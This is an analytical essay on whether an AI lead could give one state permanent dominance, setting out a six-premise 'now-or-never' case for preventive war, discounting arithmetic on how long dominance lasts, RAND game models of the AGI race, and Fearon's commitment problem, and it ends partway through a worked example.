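# Permanent dominance through AI and the now-or-never case for prevention

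## Preventive war, AI leads and the meaning of permanent dominance

Some analysts of international security think that the first state to build sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could gain a permanent lead. A government that expected a rival to gain such a lead could attack while it still had the means, or it could wait and perhaps live under the rival's power permanently. The case for attacking rests largely on the belief that the government will not get another chance to prevent this.

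Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a narrative in the United States that the two countries are already racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and President Donald Trump has since said that whoever wins AI, wins. The discussion also includes forcible prevention. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China.

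### The basic terms

A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear facility at Osirak because it feared what Iraq might do years later with a bomb. A preemptive attack, by contrast, is meant to forestall a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. The usual textbook example is Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai desert.

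An attack on a rival's AI programme would almost always be preventive rather than preemptive, because a data centre is not a sign of an imminent attack. The two are easy to confuse here because a government that believes its rival's next AI system will permanently settle the balance of power will feel as much urgency as if it were about to be attacked. But the government is trying to act before the rival becomes too strong to resist, and the rival may have no plan to attack at all.

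Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could audit a company's books, find the flaw in a guidance program and draft a treaty, each about as well as a professional in that field. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond that level.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. For example, a laboratory's AI might do a year's worth of research in a month and use the results to build a successor that does the next year's worth in a week. Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents, which now do a crucial part of AI engineering, arguably show the early stages of this. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten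 times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and practice, which would slow their effect on the economy.

The remaining term, "commitment problem", comes from the study of why wars happen. It describes a situation in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. For example, two states might share a river evenly and both prefer sharing it to fighting. If one of them will be far stronger in five years, it will then be able to take the whole river easily. It can promise now not to do so, and may mean it, but the weaker state has to consider what would make it keep that promise once it is stronger. The weaker state may decide to fight now, even though its rival has not yet taken any water.

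### How large a lead is and how long it lasts

A lead has a size and a duration, and writers on AI often confuse the two. Even the size is hard to judge when it is measured in months, because the pace of progress can change. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another, and AI then speeds up research tenfold for both. If the second laboratory stays six months behind, the gap comes to equal five years of progress at the old pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on this effect, who writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The effect also explains why Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, rejects the idea of a finishing line. A country that builds superintelligence a week before its rival does not automatically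 become supreme. Supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, and a follower whose AI stays nearly as good is unlikely to lose its independence.

Even a huge lead can be brief, and a modest one can last forever without anyone defending it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates how a lead can last, using an American economy eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight for as long as the growth continues. The absolute difference doubles each time the two economies double, so the gap can accurately be described as either constant or growing.

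A writer who calls an AI lead permanent may therefore have any of several things in mind. It helps to separate five.

Permanent dominance could mean only that the ranking lasts, with the leader (the state or bloc ahead in advanced AI) staying ahead of the follower (the one behind it) by any margin. This is a weak claim, because a leader whose output falls from 100 times the follower's to 1.1 times would still rank first but would have lost nearly everything that made its lead frightening.

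The gap between the leader and its rivals may last, like the gap between the American and British economies in Forethought's illustration. This is a stronger claim than that the leader is temporarily ahead, but it leaves open what the leader can do with its advantage.

The follower's inability to contest the leader's position may last. Whether it does depends on the follower's options rather than the size of the gap. If it lasts, the leader gets its way whatever the follower invests, copies or steals, and whichever allies it finds. A follower could close most of the gap and still be unable to contest the leader's position, if the leader could destroy its data centres whenever it came too close. Keeping one option that the leader could not take away could let another follower contest that position even while far behind.

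The leader's regime may last, meaning the people and institutions that govern the leading state. The regime can fall while everything above lasts, because the new rulers after a successful coup would inherit the data centres, the weapons and the hold over other countries. But Amadori and colleagues note that the winner of an AI race might not stay internally stable, in which case its dominance could end with the regime.

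Finally, the leader's values may change even if its regime stays in place. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe the "type shift problem", in which a government's desire to exploit an advantage can change because officials are replaced or change their minds. Rivals may suspect that this desire grows as dominance comes within reach.

Claims about lasting AI leads shift freely between these meanings, as three statements collected by Amadori and colleagues show. One could accept any of the three and doubt the others. In a pitch deck, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, a claim about followers' inability to compete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand and their values last along with their power.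 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will sabotage rivals that race for superintelligence, warn that AI surveillance might sustain an unshakable totalitarian regime.

For a follower considering war, the inability to contest the leader's dominance matters most, and it is worst when the leader's values do not last. The leader might be generous in one decade and cruel in the next, and the follower could not respond. If the leader's values were fixed, the follower would at least know what it was submitting to.

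### Permanent dominance and the terms close to it

A leader is dominant when it can impose its will on matters a follower regards as vital, above all the follower's survival as an independent state. Its dominance is permanent if the follower can never escape it by building, copying or stealing AI as good as the leader's, by allying with other weak states until together they balance the leader, or by surviving until the leader declines, breaks apart or turns its attention elsewhere. The third route is easy to overlook because the follower only has to survive. A change of government in the leading state does not free the follower if the new government keeps the same control over it.

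Nobody could observe that dominance would never be reversed, and a government could only judge how likely a reversal was over a given number of years. The strict wording is still useful because the related terms all allow for the lead to end, or for there to be no dominance at all.

The best known of them is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's term refers to technological and other advantages sufficient to enable whoever holds them "to achieve complete world domination". The definition covers what the holder could do at a given moment, so it sets no minimum duration and the holder might never use the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the term in much the same way, for AI so powerful that whoever controls it can take control over others, for instance by overwhelming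 them militarily. Patell and Guest add a requirement of duration. Their holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position "indefinitely", which makes a decisive strategic advantage close to the same thing as permanent dominance. Under Bostrom's definition, permanent dominance is only one possible result of using the advantage.

Bostrom's version seems the better one to keep, because it exposes a step that is easy to miss. Amadori and colleagues describe what they call the dominance doctrine, the family of views on which the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI overpowers all the rest. In the first stage, the leader automates AI research, and its lead grows until nobody can close it. In the second, it uses that lead to develop new weapons and defences, which give it the decisive advantage. In the third, it uses the advantage, by threat or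 by attack, to stop every other AI programme, which would make its position permanent. On this account, much of the permanence comes from what the leader does with its advantage. A leader that stopped before the third stage might or might not keep its lead. A follower that predicts permanent dominance is therefore predicting how its rival will act as well as how the technology will develop.

The newer term "decisive economic advantage" comes from Sytsma's (2026) study of the same name for the research organisation RAND. It describes a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance on relevant timescales. Sytsma contrasts it with a first-mover advantage, an initial, time-limited head start. The definition is narrower than permanent dominance in three ways. It excludes large shocks from outside the economic system, such as a war, and covers only the timescales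 that matter to strategists. It also refers only to the capacity for dominance that comes from unequal resources. Sytsma separates this capacity from any political intent to use it, so a leader could hold a decisive economic advantage for a century without ever giving the follower an order.

Lock-in is the broadest of these terms. It means a state of affairs, such as a regime or its values, that is very likely to persist for a very long time. It does not require one state to rule others. If two nuclear powers remained in a stalemate for five hundred years, that would be lock-in without dominance. An empire could also keep its subjects down while its own creed changed with every generation, in which case it would be dominant but its values would not be locked in. Forethought also distinguishes holding power from locking it in when it discusses space. Its tentative view is that, unless the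 race for resources in space is winner-takes-all, seizing them could let an already dominant country lock in its dominance but would not make a country dominant.

### Three cases to test the definition

A lead can be permanent without amounting to dominance. Suppose a leader's income stays 30% above the follower's forever. If the leader spends 3% of its income on its armed forces, the follower can match that spending with 3.9% of its own income, which many states would find tolerable. An ally with about a third of the follower's income would close the income gap altogether.

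The harder case is a leader with a hundred times the income of a follower that keeps a working nuclear deterrent. The leader can match everything the follower produces by spending 1% of its income, so the follower can't compete in a conventional arms race or an economic one. Yet the follower can still destroy some of the leader's cities if the leader tries to conquer it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this. A state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable the whole arsenal by exotic means would probably leave some warheads working, potentially dozens.

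So the leader in this case does not have permanent dominance in the full sense, because it can't control whether the follower survives. But the follower could hardly make a believable threat of nuclear retaliation over a bad trade agreement, as it could over conquest, so the leader could still dictate terms on many matters short of survival. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a leader reach its goals against any adversary, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it do so with negligible harm to itself. Deterrence can keep a leader well short of an overwhelming advantage by raising the harm it would suffer.

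The word "working" raises a further difficulty. If the lead lasts for ever, the deterrent must also work for ever, against an opponent that can spend a hundred times as much as the deterrent's owner. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that advanced AI might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence made them. Whether the case meets the definition depends on which view is right and how long it remains so.

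In the last case, the lead is overwhelming but ends after ten years. By definition this is not permanent dominance, and a follower that could be sure of the end date would have a strong reason to wait. Patell and Guest make the related point that if rivals expect an American advantage to be temporary, they need reassurance only while it lasts. Rivals would find ten years of restraint easier to believe in than restraint by every future government.

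But ten years is also long enough to disarm a country, replace its government and occupy its capital. The follower could lose its independence in the second year of a lead that ends in the tenth. Because a short lead can do permanent harm, a government that feared this could have a reason to attack even if it expected the lead to fade. But this would be a different reason, resting on a forecast that the leader will use its ten years aggressively, which it might not do. Delaney lists some of the reasons a leader might hold back: aggression would divert resources from its own rapid growth, reduce its trade, and endanger its cities if some of the follower's missiles survived.

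### The now-or-never argument in six premises

With these terms in place, the now-or-never argument can take a form that lets a reader disagree with one part at a time. It concludes that a state should act against a rival's AI lead today. Its premises are these:

1. The rival will get the lead.
2. The lead will give the rival dominance.
3. Nobody will reverse that dominance.
4. No promise by the rival can remove the danger.
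5. The state will have no later chance to act.
6. Acting now would work, at a price the state would rather pay than live under the rival's dominance.

The 30% lead fails the second premise, and the ten-year lead fails the third. Whether the hundredfold lead over a nuclear power meets the second premise is disputed, because the follower has lost almost everything except what matters most to it. CNAS raises a more general doubt about the second premise, which is that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and this could sometimes prove unworkable.

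The third and fifth premises are independent, though both seem to concern finality. A dominance that nobody can ever reverse might still be fifteen years away, which would give a state that foresaw it time to act, negotiate or prepare. The third premise would then be true and the fifth false. Conversely, this could be the last moment at which an attack could succeed, even if the dominance that follows would collapse by itself within a generation. The phrase "now or never" covers both premises, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other.

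The premises can also conflict. Delaney points out that if AI progress is very fast, a rival may not notice the danger in time, and if it is very slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. The argument fits best when AI takes months or years to put one state ahead, because the lead can then become decisive and the rival can still notice it in time.

The conclusion depends on six premises. If someone gives each a probability of 90%, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six hold is about 53%. At 80% each, it is about 26%. Delaney applies the same method to a related argument with three steps: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, it would therefore attack or sabotage American AI projects, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these steps credences of roughly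 70%, 60% and 60%, which makes the probability of all three about 25%. Such figures are personal judgments, useful mainly for showing how quickly confidence falls over several steps. They also don't settle what a state should do, because a government might take great risks to avoid a one-in-four chance of permanently losing its independence.

States have usually needed less than the threat of permanent dominance as a motive for preventive war. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), names four factors that shape the pressure for preventive attack: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, their costs, and the belief that conflict with the rival is inevitable. A large shift can be enough even if it might later reverse. The now-or-never argument is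 the special case in which the shift is permanent, which is supposed to justify risks that an ordinary decline would not.

A state that is already ahead can also have preventive motives. To keep its monopoly, a country with AGI might attack a rival that was about to get it. The RAND study estimates a low absolute probability of war, but it finds such attacks more likely than attacks to stop a monopoly from forming. The six premises describe the follower's position. A leader would have to replace the first three, since it fears losing its own superiority.

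### What leaders believe about the premises

Governments go to war because of what they believe, whether or not it is true. Patell and Guest start from this point. They think it far from clear that AI could ever give one state a decisive strategic advantage, but they warn that foreign governments may come to fear one, and may take extreme action if they think it threatens their country's survival. Those governments could be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it against them. Each doubt makes war less attractive, so the United States would have to offer less reassurance.

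RAND's study similarly argues, in a passage that Clark quotes, that the odds of preventive attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits for whoever gets there first. Clark concludes that much depends on whether national leaders become "AGI-pilled", that is, convinced that the technology will transform the world. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some evidence that such beliefs matter, from a RAND exercise in which participants had to recommend an American response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, one that would have required cutting short the government's normal procedures. This is the result one would expect, though an exercise is very different from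 a real decision about war.

People probably tend to accept the premises together. A minister who becomes convinced that an intelligence explosion has begun in a rival's laboratory will tend to accept also that the rival will get the lead, that the lead will be decisive and lasting, and that time has run out. The multiplication above depends on judging each premise separately, given the earlier ones, and a frightened government may not do that. But Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This makes a preventive war less likely, but it would also leave a government unprepared if the premises turned out to be true.

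The available evidence is also unlikely to correct either mistake quickly. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often very inaccurate. Governments can also misjudge who controls it. DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers then repeatedly linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

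## How the length of dominance changes the reward of acting early

According to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), states are racing to AGI because they expect the first to achieve it to enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. A follower weighing that prospect needs to know how much it would lose in each year of its rival's dominance and how many years the losses would continue, and to decide how much it cares about losses far in the future. Simple arithmetic with these quantities shows that permanence matters a great deal to some decision-makers and hardly at all to others.

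### The value of avoiding T years of dominance

A dominant rival could take some of the benefits a follower enjoys each year, such as good terms of trade, influence over its neighbours and a say in technical standards. Let one year of these contested benefits be worth 1, and let *d* be the share the follower loses each year under the rival's dominance. If *d* is 0.3, the follower keeps 70% of them.

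The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next year's benefit counts compared with this year's. At δ = 0.97, a benefit that arrives next year counts 97% as much as the same benefit today, and one that arrives in two years counts 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94% as much. If the losses start next year and last for T years, their total value today is

R = dδ + dδ² + … + dδ^T

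Multiplying both sides by δ pushes every term back by one year. Subtracting the result from the original sum cancels everything except the two ends, which leaves R − δR = dδ − dδ^(T+1). Dividing by 1 − δ gives

R = d·δ(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ)

As T grows, δ^T shrinks towards zero. For permanent dominance the reward therefore tends to

R = d·δ/(1 − δ)

R is the most years' worth of contested benefits the follower should be willing to give up for an action certain to prevent the dominance. An attack that might fail, or would only delay the rival, is worth less.

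With *d* at 0.3, the formula gives these rewards:

| Discount factor | 5 years | 20 years | 100 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.97 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 18.8 | 29.7 |

A government's patience affects the reward of acting early much more when dominance is permanent than when it lasts five years. For a five-year dominance, the reward is about 1.1 for the impatient government in the top row and about 1.5 for the patient one in the bottom row. For a permanent dominance, the rewards are about 2.7 and 29.7, a factor of eleven apart.

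The middle row is probably closest to how governments weigh long-term projects. In that row, the reward triples if dominance lasts 20 years instead of 5, and roughly doubles again if it lasts a century. All the follower's losses after the first century add about 0.5 to a total of 9.7. At this discount rate, the reward depends mainly on whether dominance would last for years or for generations, and literal permanence adds little beyond that. At δ = 0.99, however, the years after the first century make up more than a third of the reward.

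Suppose that a preventive war would certainly succeed, but that the follower would lose the equivalent of five years' contested benefits by fighting it. At δ = 0.97, the war is worth fighting only if it averts more than about 24 years of dominance. At δ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 18 years. At δ = 0.90, the war is never worth fighting, even against permanent dominance, because the reward can't rise above 2.7. A government in the middle row (δ = 0.97) would therefore find this war worth fighting if it believed that the rival would stay dominant for a quarter of a century, which is much easier to believe than that the dominance would be permanent.

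The reward of acting early depends as much on the yearly loss, *d*, as on the duration of dominance. Doubling *d* always doubles the reward, whereas doubling the duration from one century to two raises it only from 9.2 to 9.7 at δ = 0.97. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of deterrence by sabotage that works only if *d* is very high. The first step in Delaney's version of the theory is a near-total loss of power for China, which puts *d* close to 1. At δ = 0.97, preventing five years of total loss has a reward of about 4.6, slightly more than preventing twenty years of a 30% loss. A follower that expects a brief but ruinous dominance may therefore have as strong a motive to act early as one that expects a long and mild one.

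### Dominance that could end in any year

A follower will rarely know the date on which a dominance will end. It may be able to guess the erosion rate, written *h*, which is the chance per year that an existing dominance comes to an end. The loss in a given year then happens only if the dominance has survived until that year. It survives one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Each term of the original sum picks up one such factor for every year, so the effect is the same as replacing δ with δ(1 − h). For dominance with no fixed end date, the reward becomes

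R = d·δ(1 − h)/(1 − δ(1 − h))

An erosion rate of 1 in 220 gives dominance an average life of 220 years, roughly the average for past empires. At δ = 0.97, this dominance is worth about 8.4, close to the 9.7 for one that never ends. At δ = 0.99, it is worth about 20, compared with 29.7. The gap is larger at δ = 0.99 because the erosion rate, a little under half a percent a year, is small compared with a discount of 3% a year but considerable compared with 1%.

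The reward of acting early depends on how the length of dominance varies, as well as on its average. At δ = 0.97, the reward is 4.4 if dominance lasts exactly 20 years, but only 3.5 if it has a 5% chance of ending each year, which also makes it last 20 years on average. In the second case, about 64% of dominances would end within 20 years, and the later years of the few that last much longer count for little once discounted. A government that treats a 20-year average as a fixed 20 years would therefore overstate its reward by about a quarter.

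At δ = 0.97, it hardly matters whether the yearly chance of a dominance ending is zero or half a percent, and nobody could observe the difference. The difference between half a percent and five percent matters more, because it lowers the reward from 8.4 to 3.5. Evidence that helps distinguish those two rates therefore seems worth collecting, and history and economics might provide some.

### How patient a decision-maker should be

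Because so much depends on δ, a follower's choice of discount factor can determine whether it acts early, before anyone assesses the rival. Governments have official practices for discounting. The British Treasury, for instance, long discounted the benefits of public projects at 3.5% a year for the early decades, a discount factor of about 0.97, and at lower rates for the distant future.

Such a rate probably does not carry over to national independence. About two percentage points of the Treasury's 3.5% rate reflected the expectation that people would grow richer, so that an extra pound would mean less to them. This makes sense for a bypass but less sense for self-government, which people do not obviously value less as their incomes rise. Without the growth component, the discount factor is about 0.985, and the reward for averting permanent dominance at *d* = 0.3 roughly doubles, to about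 20.

The formula also assumes that the contested benefits stay the same size. If they grew by 2% a year, the reward at δ = 0.97 would rise from 9.7 to about 28, and if they grew faster than the government discounted them, the reward would have no limit. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might expect growth that fast. But a calculation that counts all this future wealth should also account for the fact that a very rich society would miss a share of it less. A follower left with 70% of a vastly larger economy might be materially better off than it is today.

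A ruler who expects to leave office soon has less reason than the state to care about what comes afterwards. Suppose a ruler cares only about their time in office and has a 10% chance of losing office each year. Mathematically, this chance works like an erosion rate, because the loss from dominance stops mattering to the ruler when their tenure ends. Starting from δ = 0.97, the effective discount factor falls to about 0.87. The reward for averting permanent dominance is then about 2.1, only twice the reward for averting five years of it, while the damage from a war comes at once. Such narrow self-interest should make most leaders reluctant to fight over a distant danger.

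This could be wrong in at least two ways. A leader may care about a place in history or about a successor. The rival's dominance might also threaten to remove the leader, in which case the loss to that person would be close to total from the start, and the same short tenure would give a reward of nearly 7 rather than 2.1. An autocrat who expects to lose both power and life if a hostile state becomes dominant may be far more willing to gamble than the country's own interests would justify.

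Someone who cares equally about all future generations has no reason to discount a loss merely because it comes later, but still has reason to allow for the chance that humanity won't be around to suffer it. If that chance is 0.1% a year, δ is 0.999. The reward for averting permanent dominance is then about 300, compared with about 54 for dominance that lasts 220 years on average, so the result depends mainly on whether dominance is permanent or just very long. With no discounting at all, the reward for averting permanent dominance is infinite, and so is the reward for removing even a one-in-a-million chance of it. The calculation can then justify almost any action, which makes it a poor guide to what to do.

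But caring about everyone in the future also changes which gains and losses count. A war could kill people whose descendants would otherwise have lived, or damage civilisation permanently, and these losses shouldn't be discounted either. An impartial person would also have to count what the leader's own population gains. If dominance merely moves 30% of some benefits from one country to another, much of the loss cancels out globally. It remains a loss to humanity only if the leader governs badly, destroys part of what it takes or closes off better futures. An impartial calculation therefore can't simply combine the national *d* with a discount factor near 1.

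### Why a longer future can favour conflict

The conclusion that patience favours attack may seem to contradict a well-known result in game theory, that patience helps cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A player who values the future will not give up years of cooperation for a single gain today. Political scientists call this influence of future dealings on present choices the "shadow of the future".

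The result assumes that the game stays the same from round to round. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that when winning today also makes a player stronger tomorrow, war can be the better choice even for a rational player who has not misjudged the opponent. Both sides have short-run reasons to settle, but settling means sharing what is available now and giving up the chance of a permanent advantage, whose rewards compound.

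*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) presents a model in which a higher discount factor, meaning more weight on the future, increases the reward for eliminating an opponent and makes conflict more likely. In the paper's laboratory experiment, subjects also chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) makes a similar prediction from a model in which two sides repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. In this model, the two sides waste more value when they are more likely to meet again.

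The experiment supports the direction of the effect, since people seem to respond to the length of the future roughly as the formula implies. But it doesn't support any particular number for governments. Laboratory subjects can lose some money, but a government that misjudges a war with a nuclear power can lose its cities, and that danger might outweigh any difference in patience.

### A threat to survival does not fit a yearly share

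The formula works well for losses that recur each year and stop when the dominance stops, such as worse trade terms or reduced influence. Karl Mueller, writing in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that preventive attack might look very attractive to leaders who thought that falling behind would threaten their state's survival or its position as a leading power. The threat to survival calls for a different calculation from the threat to position, because a short dominance can end a state permanently.

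If dominance lasts ten years and δ = 0.97, a follower that loses 30% of the contested benefits each year loses about 2.5 in total. Suppose instead that the follower keeps all of its benefits but faces a 3% chance each year that the leader will conquer it and permanently take everything. The chance of conquest over the decade is then about 26%, and the expected loss is about 7.5, three times as large for the same length of dominance. When the threat is to survival, the duration of dominance measures how long the follower is exposed to the danger, not how long the harm lasts.

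Even this version gives survival a finite value, with odd results. At δ = 0.97, all the contested benefits from next year to eternity are worth about 32 times one year's benefits. Taken literally, this version implies that the follower should accept its own abolition in return for 33 years' worth of those benefits today. Hardly any government would consider such an offer, because a country's existence also involves lives, institutions and a language, which the contested benefits don't include.

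Even a government that put survival above everything else would have to compare the chance of destruction under the rival's dominance with the chance of destruction in a war to prevent it. In the example above, it should not start a war that carried a 30% chance of national destruction, because the chance under the rival's dominance is 26%. In a passage that Clark quotes, the RAND study of preventive attack argues that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed that force could save them from enemies committed to their destruction without escalating to a general war that could also destroy them.

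Between nuclear powers, the threat to survival may be weak anyway. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence. He argues that a nuclear state can also respond to coercion on sufficiently important matters by raising the risk of nuclear war, which limits the leverage AGI would provide. If he is right, the yearly share better describes what the United States or China would lose, and it might be fairly modest. A government that doubted its deterrent would get a very different figure from the same formula.

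### How game models of the race handle duration

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a formal model of the AI race that includes the length of the winner's advantage only indirectly. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x*, below one half, of reaching AGI first.

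The outcome depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B), a country's gain from accelerating when its rival does not, is larger than *c*. If it is, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but mutual acceleration is too, so the countries need a way to coordinate on the better outcome.

The payoff A is an expected present value, which Abraham and colleagues describe as already discounted and adjusted for uncertainty. A and B therefore combine the duration of the advantage with its yearly size and the discount factor, so nobody can vary the duration separately. Separating it out shows how much it might matter. Suppose the leader gains each year the 0.3 that the follower loses, so that they end up 0.6 apart, and suppose *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 2. At δ = 0.97, the gain from accelerating is about 0.5 if the advantage lasts 5 years, 1.8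 if it lasts 20 and 3.9 if it lasts forever. At about 24 years, the game changes from one in which restraint can be stable into a prisoner's dilemma. At δ = 0.90, it never becomes a prisoner's dilemma, however long the advantage lasts. Two analysts could therefore agree about the technology and the danger of accidents but disagree about which game the countries are playing, only because one of them expects the lead to fade.

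The same report has a version with many rounds, all of which take place before AGI arrives. In each round AGI fails to appear with probability *p*, and the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary progress. Once AGI arrives, they receive their final payoffs and the game ends, so the follower has no later rounds in which to catch up with the leader. Abraham and colleagues suggest several extensions, including an advantage for the second mover and separate payoffs for developing AI and for spreading it through the economy. These are related to the question of duration, but Abraham and colleagues do not suggest varying how long the leader's advantage lasts.

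In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome of a single round between the United States and China. Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the lead as the gap between a frontrunner and a laggard. The size of this gap before the finish affects each side's chance of success, but it does not measure how long the winner stays dominant afterwards.

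Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes closest to assuming permanence. Tan models the choice of when to deploy AGI and sets the payoff of whoever comes second at approximately zero. In the model, a disaster that would strike both countries, whoever caused it, appears in the payoffs for both deploying and waiting, so it cancels out of the decision however patient the players are. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, states its assumption about duration explicitly, describing the winner's period of monopoly as "near infinity" and fatal for the loser.

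Although patience does not matter for the disaster, it does matter for the prize. The follower's payoff is zero only if its loss is total and practically endless. If the follower lost everything for five years and then recovered, at δ = 0.97 it would still keep about 86% of the value of its future benefits. After twenty such years, it would keep about 54%. Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser removes the pressure to deploy a dangerous system. A lead that faded on its own would have some of the same effect, without any agreement to share.

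## Why promises of restraint lose force when a power shift is final

The fourth premise of the now-or-never argument is that no promise by the rival can remove the danger. This premise rests on the commitment problem. A leader that agreed to share the gains from advanced AI would have to keep sharing them after it became strong enough to stop.

### War as a commitment problem

Because war destroys lives and resources, there is almost always some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it. They may have secrets about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about both. But even governments that know everything about each other can face a commitment problem.

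In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide the same benefits every year. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war decides the division for ever. Once the rising state has grown stronger, it will demand as much as the other will give up without fighting, and it can't bind itself today to demand less. The best it can do for the declining state is to let it have everything this year. The follower will therefore fight if its war payoff today exceeds everything it can get today plus the least that the leader can hold it to later:

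q/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δV

On the left, *q* is the follower's chance of winning a war, 1/(1 − δ) is the value of all the benefits from this year onwards, and *c* is the follower's cost of fighting. On the right, 1 is this year's benefits, and V is the value, next year, of whatever the leader will leave the follower from then on.

In this model, war can occur even if neither side is mistaken about anything and the leader is not planning an attack. The declining state fights because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. The follower also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in, the leader could not raise its demands, and the follower would not need to fight now.

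Fearon's main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing military power would let it press harder in the Balkans and might break up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised moderation, but everyone knew that once it was stronger, Austria would have to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

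### A worked example

Suppose that all the contested benefits are worth 1 a year, that the discount factor δ is 0.9, and that fighting a war reduces each side's payoff by 2. Holding all the benefits from this year onwards is then worth 10. The follower has a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 5% chance in every later year.

War today is worth 3 to the follower (half of 10, minus 2). War next year would be worth −1.5 (0.5 minus 2), so by then the follower would rather accept nothing than fight. The leader can then take everything, so V is zero. Even if the follower gets all of this year's benefits, peace is worth at most 1 to it, so it fights now. A permanent even split would have given each side 5 instead of 3.

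The result changes if the weakness is temporary or comes on slowly:

| The follower's chance of winning | War today | Peace at best |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 5% for ever | 3 | 1 |
| Falls to 5% for two years, then recovers | 3 | 3.2 |
| Falls to 5% for three years, then recovers | 3 | 2.97 |
| Falls by five points a year, down to 5% | 3 | 3.25 |

In the second row, the follower gets everything this year, nothing for two years, and then terms worth 3, because it can again threaten a war worth that much. Discounted over three years, the 3 is worth about 2.2, so the total is about 3.2. This is enough to keep the peace, provided the leader doesn't attack while it is dominant. One more year of weakness would make war the better choice for the follower. The limit is so short because the leader is assumed to drive a hard bargain even after the follower recovers. If the two went back to an even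 split, the follower would accept seven years of weakness.

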